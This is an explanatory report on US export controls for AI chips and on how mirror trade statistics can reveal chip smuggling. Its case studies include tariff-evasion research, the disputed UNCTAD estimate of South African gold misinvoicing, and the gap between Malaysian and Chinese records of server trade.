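# Detecting evasion and selective enforcement of AI chip export controls from trade data

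## What the chip controls forbid and what customs records show

Export controls on AI chips are government rules on who abroad may receive the processors that train and run AI models. The United States has the most extensive set, aimed mainly at China. The leading chips, such as Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200, are designed by American companies, and the factories in Taiwan that make them depend on American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules, issues licences and pursues violators.

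Some controlled chips still reach China. Officials call it diversion when a controlled item goes to a destination or user other than the authorised one. The amount smuggled is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025 was equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips.

Customs offices record most goods that cross a border, and economists have long used their statistics to expose smuggling, sanctions evasion and embargoes that no government admitted to. Whether the same methods work for AI chips depends on exactly what the controls prohibit and what a customs record contains.

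### The rules since 2022

The first rule controlling AI chips dates from 7 October 2022 and covered advanced computing chips and the computers that contain them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) summarises and then amends that rule. The original rule applied to a chip only if it exceeded limits on both processing performance and the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept the processing performance but exchanged data more slowly.

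The amended rule of October 2023, in force from November, dropped the test of link speed. It relies instead on total processing performance (TPP), which is in effect the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it operates on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 990 × 16, or 15,800. The main threshold is 4,800, with lower ones for chips that have high performance for their area. The rule also required a licence for shipments to some forty more countries, and to any firm headquartered in China, wherever the firm's data centre was.

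Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to stay within the 2023 limits. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, by Epoch AI's count, before the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement in April 2025. Washington lifted the restriction in July, and China then restricted H20 imports itself. A drop in Chinese chip imports in late 2025 may therefore reflect Chinese policy rather than American policy.

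The H200, a much stronger chip, became available to Chinese buyers from December 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the change into its regulations in January 2026 with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials had previously presumed that they would deny licence applications, but they now decide case by case for the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the conditions include that shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what its maker ships to customers in the United States, and that an independent laboratory on US soil must test the chips, though it may test only a sample of each batch. Licensed chips may still not ship. *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes congressional records that mark the approvals "Approved,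 not shipped", and *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia had stopped its licensed shipments by mid-November 2026.

On 14 July 2025 the trade ministry of Malaysia, a large buyer of AI servers, began to require a permit for the export, transhipment or transit of high-performance AI chips of US origin. It also reminded companies of their duty to give 30 days' notice if they suspect misuse. Importing the chips into Malaysia still did not require the permit.

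Throughout this period, a company in Malaysia or Singapore without a Chinese parent could in practice buy H100s without a US licence. The brief exception on paper was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have created a worldwide licensing system, but BIS announced that May that it would not enforce the rule. The announcement also left it unclear whether Chinese-owned firms outside China still needed licences. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that the Commerce Department issued guidance about a year later that they did.

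The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed its most recent rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on publication in the Federal Register three days later. The rule formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule and makes two other changes that matter for tracking trade flows.

Shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now requires a licence because BIS says these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the shipper reports the transactions. The reports are monthly and the first cycle began on 1 December, according to Gayed (2026) in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investors' newsletter. BIS also warned that it will consider import restrictions, a worse status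 in the licensing system and other penalties for countries that tolerate evasion.

The other change concerns remote access, or renting computing power from chips that stay in another country. This had been a lawful way for Chinese companies to use chips they could not import. BIS issued an advisory opinion in 2009 that cloud computing is not an export and reaffirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Under the new rule, a shipper needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a "significant" volume of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

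Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as an aggregate TPP of 12,000,000 across one data centre or several linked ones. At a TPP of 15,800 each, that is about 760 H100s, or 95 of the usual eight-chip servers. Smaller rentals remain lawful, and the rule exempts recommendation systems of any size run by online shops and social media companies. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. Morrison Foerster call some of BIS's statements about the legality of those earlier arrangements "contestable".

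### Who needs a licence, and why a buyer in China breaks no Chinese law

Whoever moves the goods is responsible for obtaining a licence. US law distinguishes three kinds of movement: an export leaves the United States, a re-export goes from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer changes an item's user or use within a single foreign country. For example, a Malaysian firm makes an in-country transfer when it sells its servers to another firm in Malaysia.

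US export controls can apply to a sale between two foreign companies. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) describes two extensions of the American rules that make this possible. The foreign direct product rule covers goods that foreign factories make with US technology, and the *de minimis* rule covers foreign goods with more than a set share of controlled US content. A server that a Taiwanese company builds around Nvidia chips is therefore subject to US law when it ships from Taipei to Kuala Lumpur. This complicates work with trade data, because the shipment never passes through an American port and the US government has no customs record of it.

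Foreign resellers are liable too. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) quotes the phrase "the law follows the goods" from official guidance. BIS can impose civil penalties on a foreign reseller by itself, while a criminal case requires an indictment and usually an extradition. Nvidia and the server makers are liable for what happens after a distributor resells their products only if they had "knowledge" that the buyer meant to divert them. They may not deliberately avoid such knowledge, and they must ask questions when a transaction shows warning signs. Even so, once a chip has passed through a distributor and two small resellers, usually no one with a reputation to lose is watching it.

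China has not adopted the American controls, and Epoch AI notes that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal there. That explains why the trade is so open. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* found dozens of Chinese vendors offering H100s, H200s and newer chips on AliExpress, an ordinary shopping site. Chinese police have no reason to stop these sales, though a buyer who knows that a chip was smuggled may still be violating US regulations.

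The legal asymmetry also gives the sender and receiver of smuggled chips different reasons to lie. The sender has to hide the shipment's destination or contents from authorities that might stop it. The receiver in China has no export-control offence to hide from Chinese customs, so a mirror gap (the importer's recorded value minus the exporter's for the same trade) could in principle reveal the shipment. But the receiver may still misdeclare it to avoid import taxes, to get around China's own restrictions on certain Nvidia chips, or to protect a supplier.

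### From a declaration to a statistic

Trade statistics start as declarations about single shipments. An exporter, or more often a freight agent, files each declaration, listing the parties, a description of the goods, a classification code, the quantity, the weight, the value and the partner country. Customs officers use it to charge duty and choose what to inspect. A statistical office then checks for gross errors, removes the names, adds up all declarations with the same code, partner and month, and publishes the totals. Most governments send their totals to the United Nations, which collects them in its Comtrade database. Taiwan is not a UN member, and its trade appears there under "Other Asia, not elsewhere specified".

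The importing country follows the same steps with its own declaration. Every flow should therefore appear twice, and statisticians call the pair mirror statistics. The two figures rarely agree, even when everyone reports honestly, and recording conventions account for much of the difference.

Value is the simplest case. UN guidelines ask countries to record exports *free on board* (FOB), which is the value of the goods at the exporter's border, and imports at *cost, insurance and freight* (CIF), which adds the cost of getting them to the importer's border. If a server is worth $300,000 when it leaves Taiwan and its air freight and insurance cost $3,000, Taiwan records $300,000 and Malaysia records $303,000. Some countries depart from the guidelines. The United States, for example, excludes freight and insurance from its headline import figures.

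The partner country causes more trouble, because a single shipment can have several:

- The *country of origin* is where the goods were made or last substantially transformed. Importers normally report this one.
- The *country of consignment* is the one that dispatched the goods to the importer, if no sale or other commercial operation interrupted the journey on the way.
- The *country of last known destination* is where, as far as the exporter knows at the time, the goods will end up. Exporters normally report this one.

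Suppose a Taiwanese manufacturer sells a server to a dealer in Singapore, who later resells it to a customer in Malaysia. Taiwan records an export to Singapore, and Malaysia records an import of Taiwanese origin. Someone who compares Taiwan's exports to Malaysia with Malaysia's imports from Taiwan will find an import with no matching export, even though everyone followed the rules and reported the trade truthfully.

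The term "origin" can also mislead readers who know it from export control law. Malaysia's permit applies to AI chips "of US origin", which most people take to include Nvidia's products. But customs declarations for the same hardware often list Taiwan as the origin because it was made there, so a search of Malaysian trade data for American chips would miss it.

US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, but Hong Kong keeps its own customs statistics, so a chip that moves from Hong Kong to Shenzhen counts as an export. Miller (2025) points out in *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?* that this inflates UN figures for world trade in chips. A country's trade totals exclude goods that pass through in transit, and countries differ in how they treat goods held in free zones and bonded warehouses.

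### National totals and shipment-level records

Published trade totals are suited to questions about whole classes of goods. Bonnet and colleagues used monthly Comtrade figures from January 2017 to August 2024, for 32 product codes along the semiconductor supply chain, and compared products under US controls with products and destinations that the controls did not cover. They estimate that the controls cut US chip exports to China by 21%. The estimate is useful, but the data are coarse. The product codes combine controlled chips with many uncontrolled ones, and the figures do not count an Nvidia processor shipped directly from Taiwan to its customer as a US export.

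Tracking a particular company requires shipment-level records, the individual entries with names and descriptions. Commercial data vendors sell access to some countries' customs entries. On one such site, 52WMB, WireScreen found that a reseller from the Chinese city of Foshan had sent semiconductors and servers to Russian companies within the past three years. Coverage is patchy. The United States discloses the cargo manifests of ships arriving at its ports, though importers can ask to have their names withheld. It does not disclose aircraft manifests, and expensive servers are often shipped by air.

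The best records for this purpose are export filings that outsiders cannot see. Before goods leave the United States, the exporter must file Electronic Export Information through the government's Automated Export System. For licensed goods, the filing includes the export control classification number, a code that BIS assigns by technical performance, so it identifies a controlled AI chip directly. BIS, the Census Bureau and Customs and Border Protection can all consult these filings. Avellar and Grunewald explain that the government does not publish them because of commercial confidentiality and national security. A federal statute also protects them from disclosure unless the Commerce Department finds that the national interest requires it. Outside researchers work with totals that the Census Bureau compiles from the filings, and these totals omit the control number.

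### Where AI hardware sits in the Harmonized System

The code that does appear in public statistics comes from the Harmonized System (HS), a classification of all traded goods that is identical worldwide to six digits and that countries subdivide as they like after that. AI hardware falls under three of its four-digit headings, according to its physical form at the border:

| Heading | What it covers | AI hardware under it | What else shares the code |
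|---|---|---|---|
| 8471 | Computers and their units | Complete servers, mostly in 8471.50 or 8471.49; some accelerator cards in 8471.80 | Ordinary web and storage servers, office computer systems |
| 8473 | Parts and accessories of office machines and computers | Boards that carry AI chips, in 8473.30 | Motherboards, memory modules, computer cases |
| 8542 | Integrated circuits | Bare processors, in 8542.31 | Processors for phones, cars and washing machines |

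No six-digit code isolates AI chips or AI servers. A chip's heading also changes during production, from 8542 to 8473 when a factory mounts it on a board, and to 8471 once the board is inside a server. The chip then no longer appears in chip trade statistics, because the customs declaration covers the finished server and not its components. Across the whole industry, Miller estimates that around $50 billion worth of chips a year enter the United States inside other goods, more than the $40 billion that the country records as chip imports. Most of the value of AI hardware is in the embedded chips, so a study limited to heading 8542 would miss most of the relevant trade.

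National subdivisions go further, to eight digits in the European Union and ten in the United States, but they generally classify goods by form and function, not by the performance thresholds in export control law. A partial exception dates from January 2026, when the US government put a 25% tariff on a narrow class of advanced chips defined by processing performance and memory bandwidth. The tariff gives American customs officers a code for imports of certain AI chips, but it applies only at the US border and does not cover a server flown from Taiwan to Malaysia.

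The next revision of the HS takes effect on 1 January 2028, so shipments before that date will not carry any new codes it introduces for computing hardware. Even a new six-digit code would probably not match the controls for long, because governments revise the HS only about every five years, and BIS rewrote its definition of a controlled chip after twelve months.

### The paper trail of one server

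Take an eight-chip Nvidia server that a Taiwanese manufacturer assembles and sells to the operator of a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia. If all the parties are honest, it leaves these records:

| Stage | Record | What it contains | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory chips arrive in Taiwan from South Korea | Korean export and Taiwanese import declarations | Heading 8542, origin South Korea | Public as monthly totals |
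| Server leaves Taiwan | Taiwanese export declaration | Heading 8471, FOB value, last known destination Malaysia | Public as monthly totals |
| Server is in the air | Air waybill | Shipper, recipient, weight, short description | The carrier, the parties and customs |
| Stop in Singapore (some routes) | Nothing in the trade totals if it stays in transit; an import and a re-export if a dealer takes it into stock | Heading 8471, origin Taiwan | Public as monthly totals, if recorded |
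| Server enters Malaysia | Malaysian import declaration | Heading 8471, CIF value, origin Taiwan | Public as monthly totals |
| Server goes into a rack | Operator's inventory | Serial number, location | The operator, and an inspector if one comes |
| Customer abroad rents the server | Contract, invoices and usage logs | Customer's name, computing time | The operator and the customer |

The processors may not appear in trade data until the server does. If one factory in Taiwan makes and packages them and another in Taiwan mounts them, they first cross a border inside the finished server. There is no American export filing for any stage. Before 19 November 2026, BIS would usually have received nothing about such a sale. Since then, it should receive either a licence application or, if the operator has an American parent, a report of the sale.

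US regulators care most about the last two rows, and no customs office is involved in either. If the operator sells the server to another company in Johor, US law treats the sale as an in-country transfer that may need a licence, but Malaysian trade statistics don't change. The same holds if a company in Shanghai rents it. The server produces another customs record, along with an application for a Malaysian permit, only if it leaves Malaysia and the shipper declares what it is.

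## Mirror gaps: when exporter and importer report different trade

In symbols, the mirror gap is M − X, where M is the importing country's recorded value and X is the exporting country's. For a $300,000 server that costs $3,000 to ship and insure, honest records leave a gap of $3,000. Economists who compare many products usually take logarithms:

log gap = ln M − ln X = ln (M / X)

For small differences, the log gap is close to a percentage difference, so the server's gap of about 0.01 is about 1%. It also gives a product traded in billions of dollars no more weight than one traded in thousands. But because zero has no logarithm, a study using log gaps drops every flow that only one country recorded, and a completely concealed shipment can produce such a flow. One remedy is to use (M − X) / (M + X), which runs from −1 when the import record is missing to +1 when the export record is missing.

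Under this definition, a positive gap means missing exports and a negative gap means missing imports. Some papers reverse the sign. *Trade Related Illicit Financial Flows in Developing Europe 2013–2022* (2026), by the Washington research group Global Financial Integrity, drops the sign by using the absolute difference. This loses information, because the sign depends on which customs office the trader had a reason to deceive.

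### Missing imports in China

The best-known mirror study, *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion* (Fisman and Wei, 2003; published in the Journal of Political Economy in 2004), is about tariff evasion. It compares Hong Kong's recorded exports to China in 1998 with China's recorded imports from Hong Kong for each six-digit product category. The "evasion gap" is exports minus imports, so a larger gap means that more imports are missing.

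China taxed its imports very unevenly. Tariff and value-added tax together ranged from 13% to 104%, with an average of 36%. Lying about a highly taxed product saves more money, so if evasion causes the gap, it should widen as the tax rises. The basic regression is:

ln X − ln M = α + β × tax + error

α captures anything that affects all products alike, and β is the effect of tax. Fisman and Wei estimated β at 2.93 across 1,663 products, with a standard error of 0.74, so each extra percentage point of tax is associated with about 3% more evasion. Most of the effect came from products taxed at more than 34%.

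Hong Kong is a difficult place to apply this method because much of what it ships to China comes from elsewhere. China is supposed to attribute those goods to their country of origin, but it wrongly counted some as imports from Hong Kong. For the average product, China therefore recorded slightly more than Hong Kong's own exports, which taken alone suggests no evasion. Fisman and Wei answer that a product carries the same tax whichever origin China records, so the importer gains nothing from the mistake and it should not vary with the tax rate. The mistake changes α and adds noise, but it does not bias β.

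Tax rates explained only 2% of the variation in the gap, so the evidence of cheating comes from the pattern across many products. The gap for any single product can't show much about whether its importers cheat.

An importer can save tax by declaring a lower price, a smaller quantity or a similar product with a lower rate. To detect the relabelling, Fisman and Wei added the average tax on other products under the same four-digit heading. If importers relabel goods, a product's imports should go missing more often when its neighbours are taxed lightly. They then ran the regression on quantities as well as values. For the 981 products with complete data, the coefficients were:

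| Evasion gap measured in | Product's own tax | Tax on similar products | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 8.32 | −4.65 | 3.67 |
| Quantity | 8.37 | −7.93 | 0.44 |

The last column shows the effect of raising both taxes by the same amount. Mislabelling then saves no more tax than before, and the quantity gap barely changes. The value gap still widens, which suggests importers also understate prices. Fisman and Wei call the evidence for mislabelling strong and the evidence for understated prices limited, and they find no sign that importers under-report total quantities.

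Furniture is an example of the relabelling. In 1996 the evasion gap was on average 64% higher for the most heavily taxed types of furniture than for the most lightly taxed. After China made the rates uniform in 1997, the difference fell to about 3%.

Two further tests support the tax explanation. Many goods entered China exempt from tariffs, and the official tax rate had almost no effect on the gap for products that were wholly exempt. China also cut import taxes between 1997 and 1998, and the gap tended to fall more for products with larger cuts.

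This design would be hard to copy for AI chips because it relies on hundreds of products taxed at different rates. AI hardware falls under three headings, and a chip is either controlled or not, so most of the useful comparisons have to be between dates and between trading partners.

### Which record goes missing

Suppose that goods worth T really do travel from one country to another. Exporters conceal a share s from their own customs office, importers conceal a share r from theirs, and freight adds a fraction f to the value. Then:

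X = (1 − s) × T

M = (1 − r) × (1 + f) × T

ln M − ln X = ln (1 + f) + ln (1 − r) − ln (1 − s)

A tariff evader hides goods from the importing office, so r is positive, s is zero and, apart from freight, the gap is negative. A chip smuggler has reason to hide goods from the exporting office, so s is positive and the gap is positive. If both sides conceal the same share, the last two terms cancel and only freight remains.

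Suppose $100 million worth of servers goes to China, including $10 million worth that dealers smuggle out undeclared. The exporting country records $90 million. With freight at 1%, China records $101 million if the buyers declare everything, so the gap is $11 million. If the buyers hide half of the smuggled servers, the gap falls to about $6 million. If they hide all of them, the gap is $0.9 million, which is the freight on the declared exports.

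Other kinds of false declaration leave their own signs:

| What the trader does | Usual motive | Sign of M − X |
|---|---|---|
| Importer understates the value or lands goods undeclared | Avoid import tax | Negative |
| Importer declares a similar product | Avoid import tax | Negative under the true code, positive under the false one |
| Exporter ships goods undeclared | Evade an export control or tax | Positive |
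| Exporter declares a different product | Evade an export control or tax | Positive under the true code, negative under the false one |
| Exporter names a false destination | Evade an export control | Positive with the true destination, negative with the false one if the goods never enter it |
| Exporter understates the price, or importer overstates it | Move money out of the exporter's country, or the importer's | Positive |
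| Exporter overstates the value | Collect export subsidies | Negative |
| Both sides conceal the goods, or make the same false declaration | Any | None |

A positive gap could therefore reflect either chip smuggling or capital flight. Comparing quantities helps to separate the two, because a false price does not change the number of servers on either record.

Most guidance on mirror statistics assumes tariff evasion. *The Use of Mirror Data by Customs Administrations* (Geourjon, Laporte and Montagnat-Rentier, 2023), a technical note from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), reasons that exporters generally have little incentive to misdeclare, so any false declaration is probably the importer's. Under export controls, the exporter has more reason to misdeclare than the importer. The note also says that customs offices check imports more carefully than exports because they tax imports. This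 helps detect smuggled chips, since smugglers have less reason to falsify the import record, which is also the more carefully checked one. But careless export records also produce positive gaps without any smuggling.

### Innocent causes and how to rule them out

Freight raises the import value, so it looks like missing exports. A customs office can remove it by using the value before freight recorded in its own declarations. Outsiders must either compare quantities or assume a freight cost. *Trade Misinvoicing in Primary Commodities in Developing Countries* (UNCTAD, 2016), a study for the UN's trade and development agency, assumed 10% of the export value. *Gaps in Trade Data ≠ Criminal Money Laundering* (Forstater, 2017), a post for the think tank Center for Global Development, gives an example where that is too low. Iron ore worth $51 a tonne at the exporter's port cost $9 a tonne to ship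 to China, so with a 10% allowance an honest sale would appear under-invoiced by about 8%. For AI servers, 10% is probably far too high. If freight costs 1%, the allowance could hide missing exports worth 9% of the recorded trade.

Exporter and importer totals can differ when goods leave in one period and arrive in the next. Cantens (2015), in the World Customs Organization research paper *Mirror Analysis and Revenue Fraud*, writes that late arrivals from the previous year will probably offset this year's. This holds if trade is steady, but if exports grow by 5% a month and the journey takes a month, the importer's annual total will be about 5% lower than the exporter's. Analysts can correct for this by shifting one series by the transit time. The delay is unlikely to be mistaken for chip smuggling, because servers sent by air arrive within days and, in a growing trade, the delay pushes the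 gap in the negative direction.

Re-exports and rules of origin are a bigger problem. Suppose a Swiss trading company buys $100 of Zambian copper and has it delivered to Germany. Zambia records an export to Switzerland, and Germany records an import from Zambia. The gap is −$100 with Switzerland and +$100 with Germany, although nobody has lied. Adding the gaps across all partners correctly gives zero, while adding their absolute values gives $200. Analysts can also make sure that the export figures include re-exports, and use the country of consignment for imports where the importing country publishes it.

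An UNCTAD study ran into this problem with Zambian copper. Switzerland was the top buyer in Zambia's export records, but almost none of the copper appeared in Swiss import records. The July 2016 version of the study estimated that exporters had overstated Zambia's copper exports by $17.3 billion. The December revision excluded Switzerland but kept the countries where the copper had probably gone, and concluded that exporters had understated them by $14.5 billion. Forstater points out that this treats ordinary trade through Swiss companies as evidence of fraud.

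Gaps can arise when two customs offices classify the same goods under different codes. One office could plausibly classify an AI accelerator as a computer unit (8471.80) and another as a computer part (8473.30). Combining trade under the two codes should remove such a gap, but Geourjon and colleagues warn that it can also hide fraud, because mislabelled goods produce the same pair of offsetting gaps. Comparing trading partners can help distinguish the two. An honest disagreement should affect trade with every country that classifies the product the other way, while a smuggler's false label should appear mainly in trade with the restricted country.

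Some figures are missing because statistical offices suppress them for confidentiality, for example when so few firms trade a product that a total would expose one firm's business. Servers could be affected, since a few companies make most of them. An analyst can read the office's notes on suppressed codes and look for the missing value under broader headings or unspecified partners. The database itself can also have gaps in its records. Comtrade had no record of South African platinum exports for 2000 and 2002, and Forstater notes that UNCTAD counted those two years as billions of dollars of under-invoicing, although South Africa's revenue service had recorded normal exports.

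No list of innocent causes is complete, so it helps to look at trade in which nobody had the same reason to lie. Such a comparison is called a placebo test, and the tariff-exempt goods in Fisman and Wei are one example. A placebo test for AI chips could be:

(change in the gap for controlled goods sent to China) − (change in the gap for similar uncontrolled goods sent to China)

with both changes measured from before the controls to after. Freight costs, re-export practices and differences in record-keeping drop out if they affect both groups equally. The analyst can also use placebo partners, by comparing shipments of the same controlled goods to countries that face no restriction.

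The placebo product has to travel by routes similar to those of the controlled product, and smugglers must not be disguising controlled goods as the placebo. If they declare $10 million of AI servers as the placebo product, the gap for servers rises by $10 million and the gap for the placebo falls by $10 million. The difference between the two gaps then rises by $20 million, twice the value of the misdeclared servers. The test can also fail if a government changes how it records the controlled product around the time the controls begin.

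### South Africa's missing gold

UNCTAD's study is best known for its claim about gold. According to the July version, by the economist Léonce Ndikumana, South Africa recorded gold exports of $34.5 billion between 2000 and 2014, while its trading partners recorded imports of $116.2 billion (both in 2014 dollars). Allowing 10% for freight left $78.2 billion of missing exports, which Ndikumana called "pure smuggling". The gap was huge, lasted for years, and was in the direction one would expect from export smuggling.

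Most of the gap came from a difference in classification. Until 2011, South Africa recorded most of its gold exports as "monetary" gold, a category for gold that monetary authorities hold as a financial asset. Those exports did not appear in the Comtrade figures that Ndikumana used. The importing countries classified the same gold as non-monetary. South Africa also recorded most of its gold exports without a destination country.

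The South African Chamber of Mines commissioned the consultancy Eunomix to check the claim. *A review of the UNCTAD report on trade misinvoicing* (Eunomix, 2017) used export figures from the central bank and production figures from the national statistics office and the Chamber. The three sources agreed closely and averaged $97.2 billion over the fifteen years. That cut the gap to $19.5 billion, or $9.8 billion after accounting for freight. The Chamber had an obvious interest in the result, but two of the three sources were public bodies.

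Data in UNCTAD's own revision support the same conclusion. The revision restricts the gold estimate to non-monetary gold in 2000–2010 and still finds about $57 billion of missing exports. But one of its tables also lists $82.6 billion of monetary gold exports for those years, from South African government data. With the two categories combined, South Africa exported $85.4 billion of gold and its partners imported $59.8 billion, so no exports are missing for that period and, if anything, some imports are.

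The remaining gap in Eunomix's figures comes entirely from 2011 to 2014, when the partners' imports exceeded the South African average by about $24 billion. According to Eunomix, a likely explanation is that South Africa refined gold from other African countries and the buyers recorded it as South African. The government data for the same four years show exports somewhat larger than the partners' imports, so it is unclear whether there was a real gap even then.

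UNCTAD officials argued that the discrepancies were too large to come from errors or differences in method. Forstater calls this argument circular, and the gold case supports her. A difference in classification can remove nearly all of a country's trade from one record, whereas smuggling alongside a legal trade usually removes only part of it. The size of a gap is therefore a poor guide to whether smuggling occurred, although a near-total gap means something different for a product that nobody may legally export.

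In February 2017 the head of UNCTAD conceded that the study had been wrong to "blankly generalise" that the differences were misinvoicing (false prices or quantities on trade documents). *Illicit Financial Flows and Trade Misinvoicing* (Forstater, 2017) recounts that UNCTAD nevertheless said later that year that it stood by the study. Other estimates changed more. Global Financial Integrity reduced its figure for South Africa from $21 billion a year to $7 billion, partly because it stopped matching the country's exports partner by partner. It cut its figure for India by 85% after discovering that official statistics included large gold exports to Switzerland that it had counted as misinvoiced.

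### How customs offices use gaps they cannot fully explain

Nitsch (2017), in *Trade Misinvoicing in Developing Countries*, argues against such estimates in general. Traders make false declarations for many different reasons, so a gap is hard to interpret, and the totals depend so heavily on the analyst's assumptions that believing them is largely a matter of faith. Cantens reports another objection, that the partner's figures may themselves be wrong.

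These objections are very damaging to dollar totals like UNCTAD's, but less so to a study like Fisman and Wei's, which does not depend on how much of the average gap is fraud. It assumes only that honest errors are unrelated to the tax rate. Geourjon and colleagues list later studies that linked mirror gaps to tax rates in India and several African countries, including one on politically connected importers in Tunisia.

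Customs offices use mirror gaps to decide what to inspect. Cantens, who draws on work with the customs services of Cameroon and Ecuador, accepts that no method can measure the exact amount of fraud. But an office with few inspectors mainly needs to know which products to check first, and the relative sizes of the gaps are enough for that. Mirror data also come from outside the office, which is valuable where corrupt inspectors might not record the fraud they find.

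In Geourjon and colleagues' procedure, staff start with the office's own import declarations, valued without freight and added up by six-digit code and country of consignment. They match these to the exports that partner countries reported to Comtrade, leaving out countries that reported nothing, and calculate M − X and M / X for both value and weight. They also keep the unmatched flows, both "orphan imports", which only the importer recorded, and "lost exports", which only the exporter recorded. Then they look for an innocent explanation for each large gap and check whether the traders involved have a history of fraud.

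Whatever still looks suspicious goes to auditors, who can demand documents from the importer or ask the exporting country's customs service for help. Any case has to rest on what the audit finds, because the gap itself is not evidence of an offence.

Geourjon and colleagues report that one customs service credited mirror analysis with contributing significantly to a doubling of the unpaid duties its audits detected between 2020 and 2022. At another, 15% of the duties recovered after clearance came from audits that began with a mirror gap. Both figures come from the services themselves and lack a comparison group, but they are based on fraud that auditors confirmed.

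The last step is much harder for export controls. An office chasing unpaid tariffs has jurisdiction over the importer. If chips leave a country undeclared, the only trace may be in China's import statistics, which do not name the buyer. The exporting country can search its own declarations for a false code or destination, but if the smuggler filed no declaration, it would need Chinese customs to identify the importer. Chinese customs would have little reason to help, because selling the chips is legal in China.

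## The missing server exports between Malaysia and China

Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysian customs recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Juniewicz describes this gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Ordinary trade can also cause recorded imports to exceed recorded exports, so the case for smuggling depends on how much of the gap has an innocent explanation.

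### The size of the gap

M − X = $3.8 billion − $0.6 billion = $3.2 billion

M / X = 3.8 / 0.6 = 6.3

Freight explains almost none of the gap. A generous 10% margin for freight would add only $0.06 billion to the recorded exports. The missing servers would also have cost money to ship, but taking 10% off the entire Chinese figure still leaves a gap of about $2.8 billion.

Late arrivals don't explain the missing exports either. About $3.2 billion worth of servers would have had to leave Malaysia before January 2024 and reach China afterwards. China's imports from Malaysia under code 8471.50, which covers most complete servers, totaled only $468 million in all of 2023, according to TrendEconomy's *Annual International Trade Statistics by Country (HS)* (2024).

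Importers sometimes overstate prices to move money out of China, which also makes the gap positive. Some may have done so here, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap. If both countries had counted the same servers, the Chinese buyers would have had to declare them at an average of more than six times the Malaysian price.

If smuggling explains the missing exports, we can estimate its extent with the model from the previous section. Assuming that freight is 1% and that Chinese buyers declared everything, exporters hid about 84% of the trade from Malaysian customs. If the buyers also hid a fifth of the servers from Chinese customs, the true trade was about $4.7 billion and the missing exports were $4.1 billion. So if the cause is smuggling, $3.2 billion is closer to a minimum for the missing exports than to a best guess.

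The gap also seems to have grown. China recorded $468 million of imports from Malaysia under 8471.50 in 2023, so that year's gap was at most $468 million, even if Malaysia recorded no exports under the code. The gap averaged $1.6 billion a year in 2024–25, more than three times the 2023 maximum, assuming that most of the servers in Juniewicz's figures fall under the same code.

Growth in the imports is not suspicious by itself, though, because China was legally buying Nvidia's H20 for much of this period, and the trade statistics do not distinguish servers containing H20s from those containing H100s. Why Malaysia did not record the exports is therefore a separate question from whether the servers contained controlled chips.

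### Servers sold through Hong Kong or Singapore

The innocent explanation most likely to account for billions of dollars is that the two countries recorded different trading partners, because China records the origin of goods and Malaysia records their last known destination. Suppose a plant in Malaysia assembles $1 million worth of H20 servers in 2024 and sells them to a distributor in Hong Kong, who later finds a buyer in Shenzhen. Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong, and China records an import from Malaysia. The sale adds $1 million to the gap, even though everyone reported it accurately and nobody needed a US licence at the time. A distributor in Singapore would have the same effect.

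Chinese data for 2023 suggest that this matters in practice. Hong Kong was the largest buyer of China's exports under 8471.50, at $3.77 billion, yet it was not among the ten largest sources of China's imports under the code. The tenth, the United Kingdom, supplied only $41 million. The third-largest source was China itself, at $735 million, which represents goods made in China that were exported and then brought back. Some of them probably came back through Hong Kong, but the import figures would not show it.

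Hong Kong's own statistics offer a way to test the explanation, because they track re-exports by both origin and destination. If it is right, three figures for 2024–25 should all be large:

- Malaysia's recorded server exports to Hong Kong
- Hong Kong's recorded server imports from Malaysia
- Hong Kong's re-exports to mainland China of servers made in Malaysia

The last of these would have to be about $3.2 billion to close the whole gap, and a few hundred million dollars would still leave most of it open. The same test is harder to apply to Singapore because it has many data centres of its own, so large Malaysian exports there would not show that the servers had gone on to China.

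If the gap closed in this way, it would show that the exporters had not lied to Malaysian customs, but not that they had obeyed US export law. The United States treats Hong Kong as part of China, so an H100 server truthfully declared for Hong Kong still needs a US licence. There is also some evidence that restricted chips take this route. WireScreen identified several Chinese companies that claim to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia from warehouses in Hong Kong, and at least one says it has sourced chips from Malaysia. Chips that go on to Russia would not appear in China's imports, so they cannot explain the gap.

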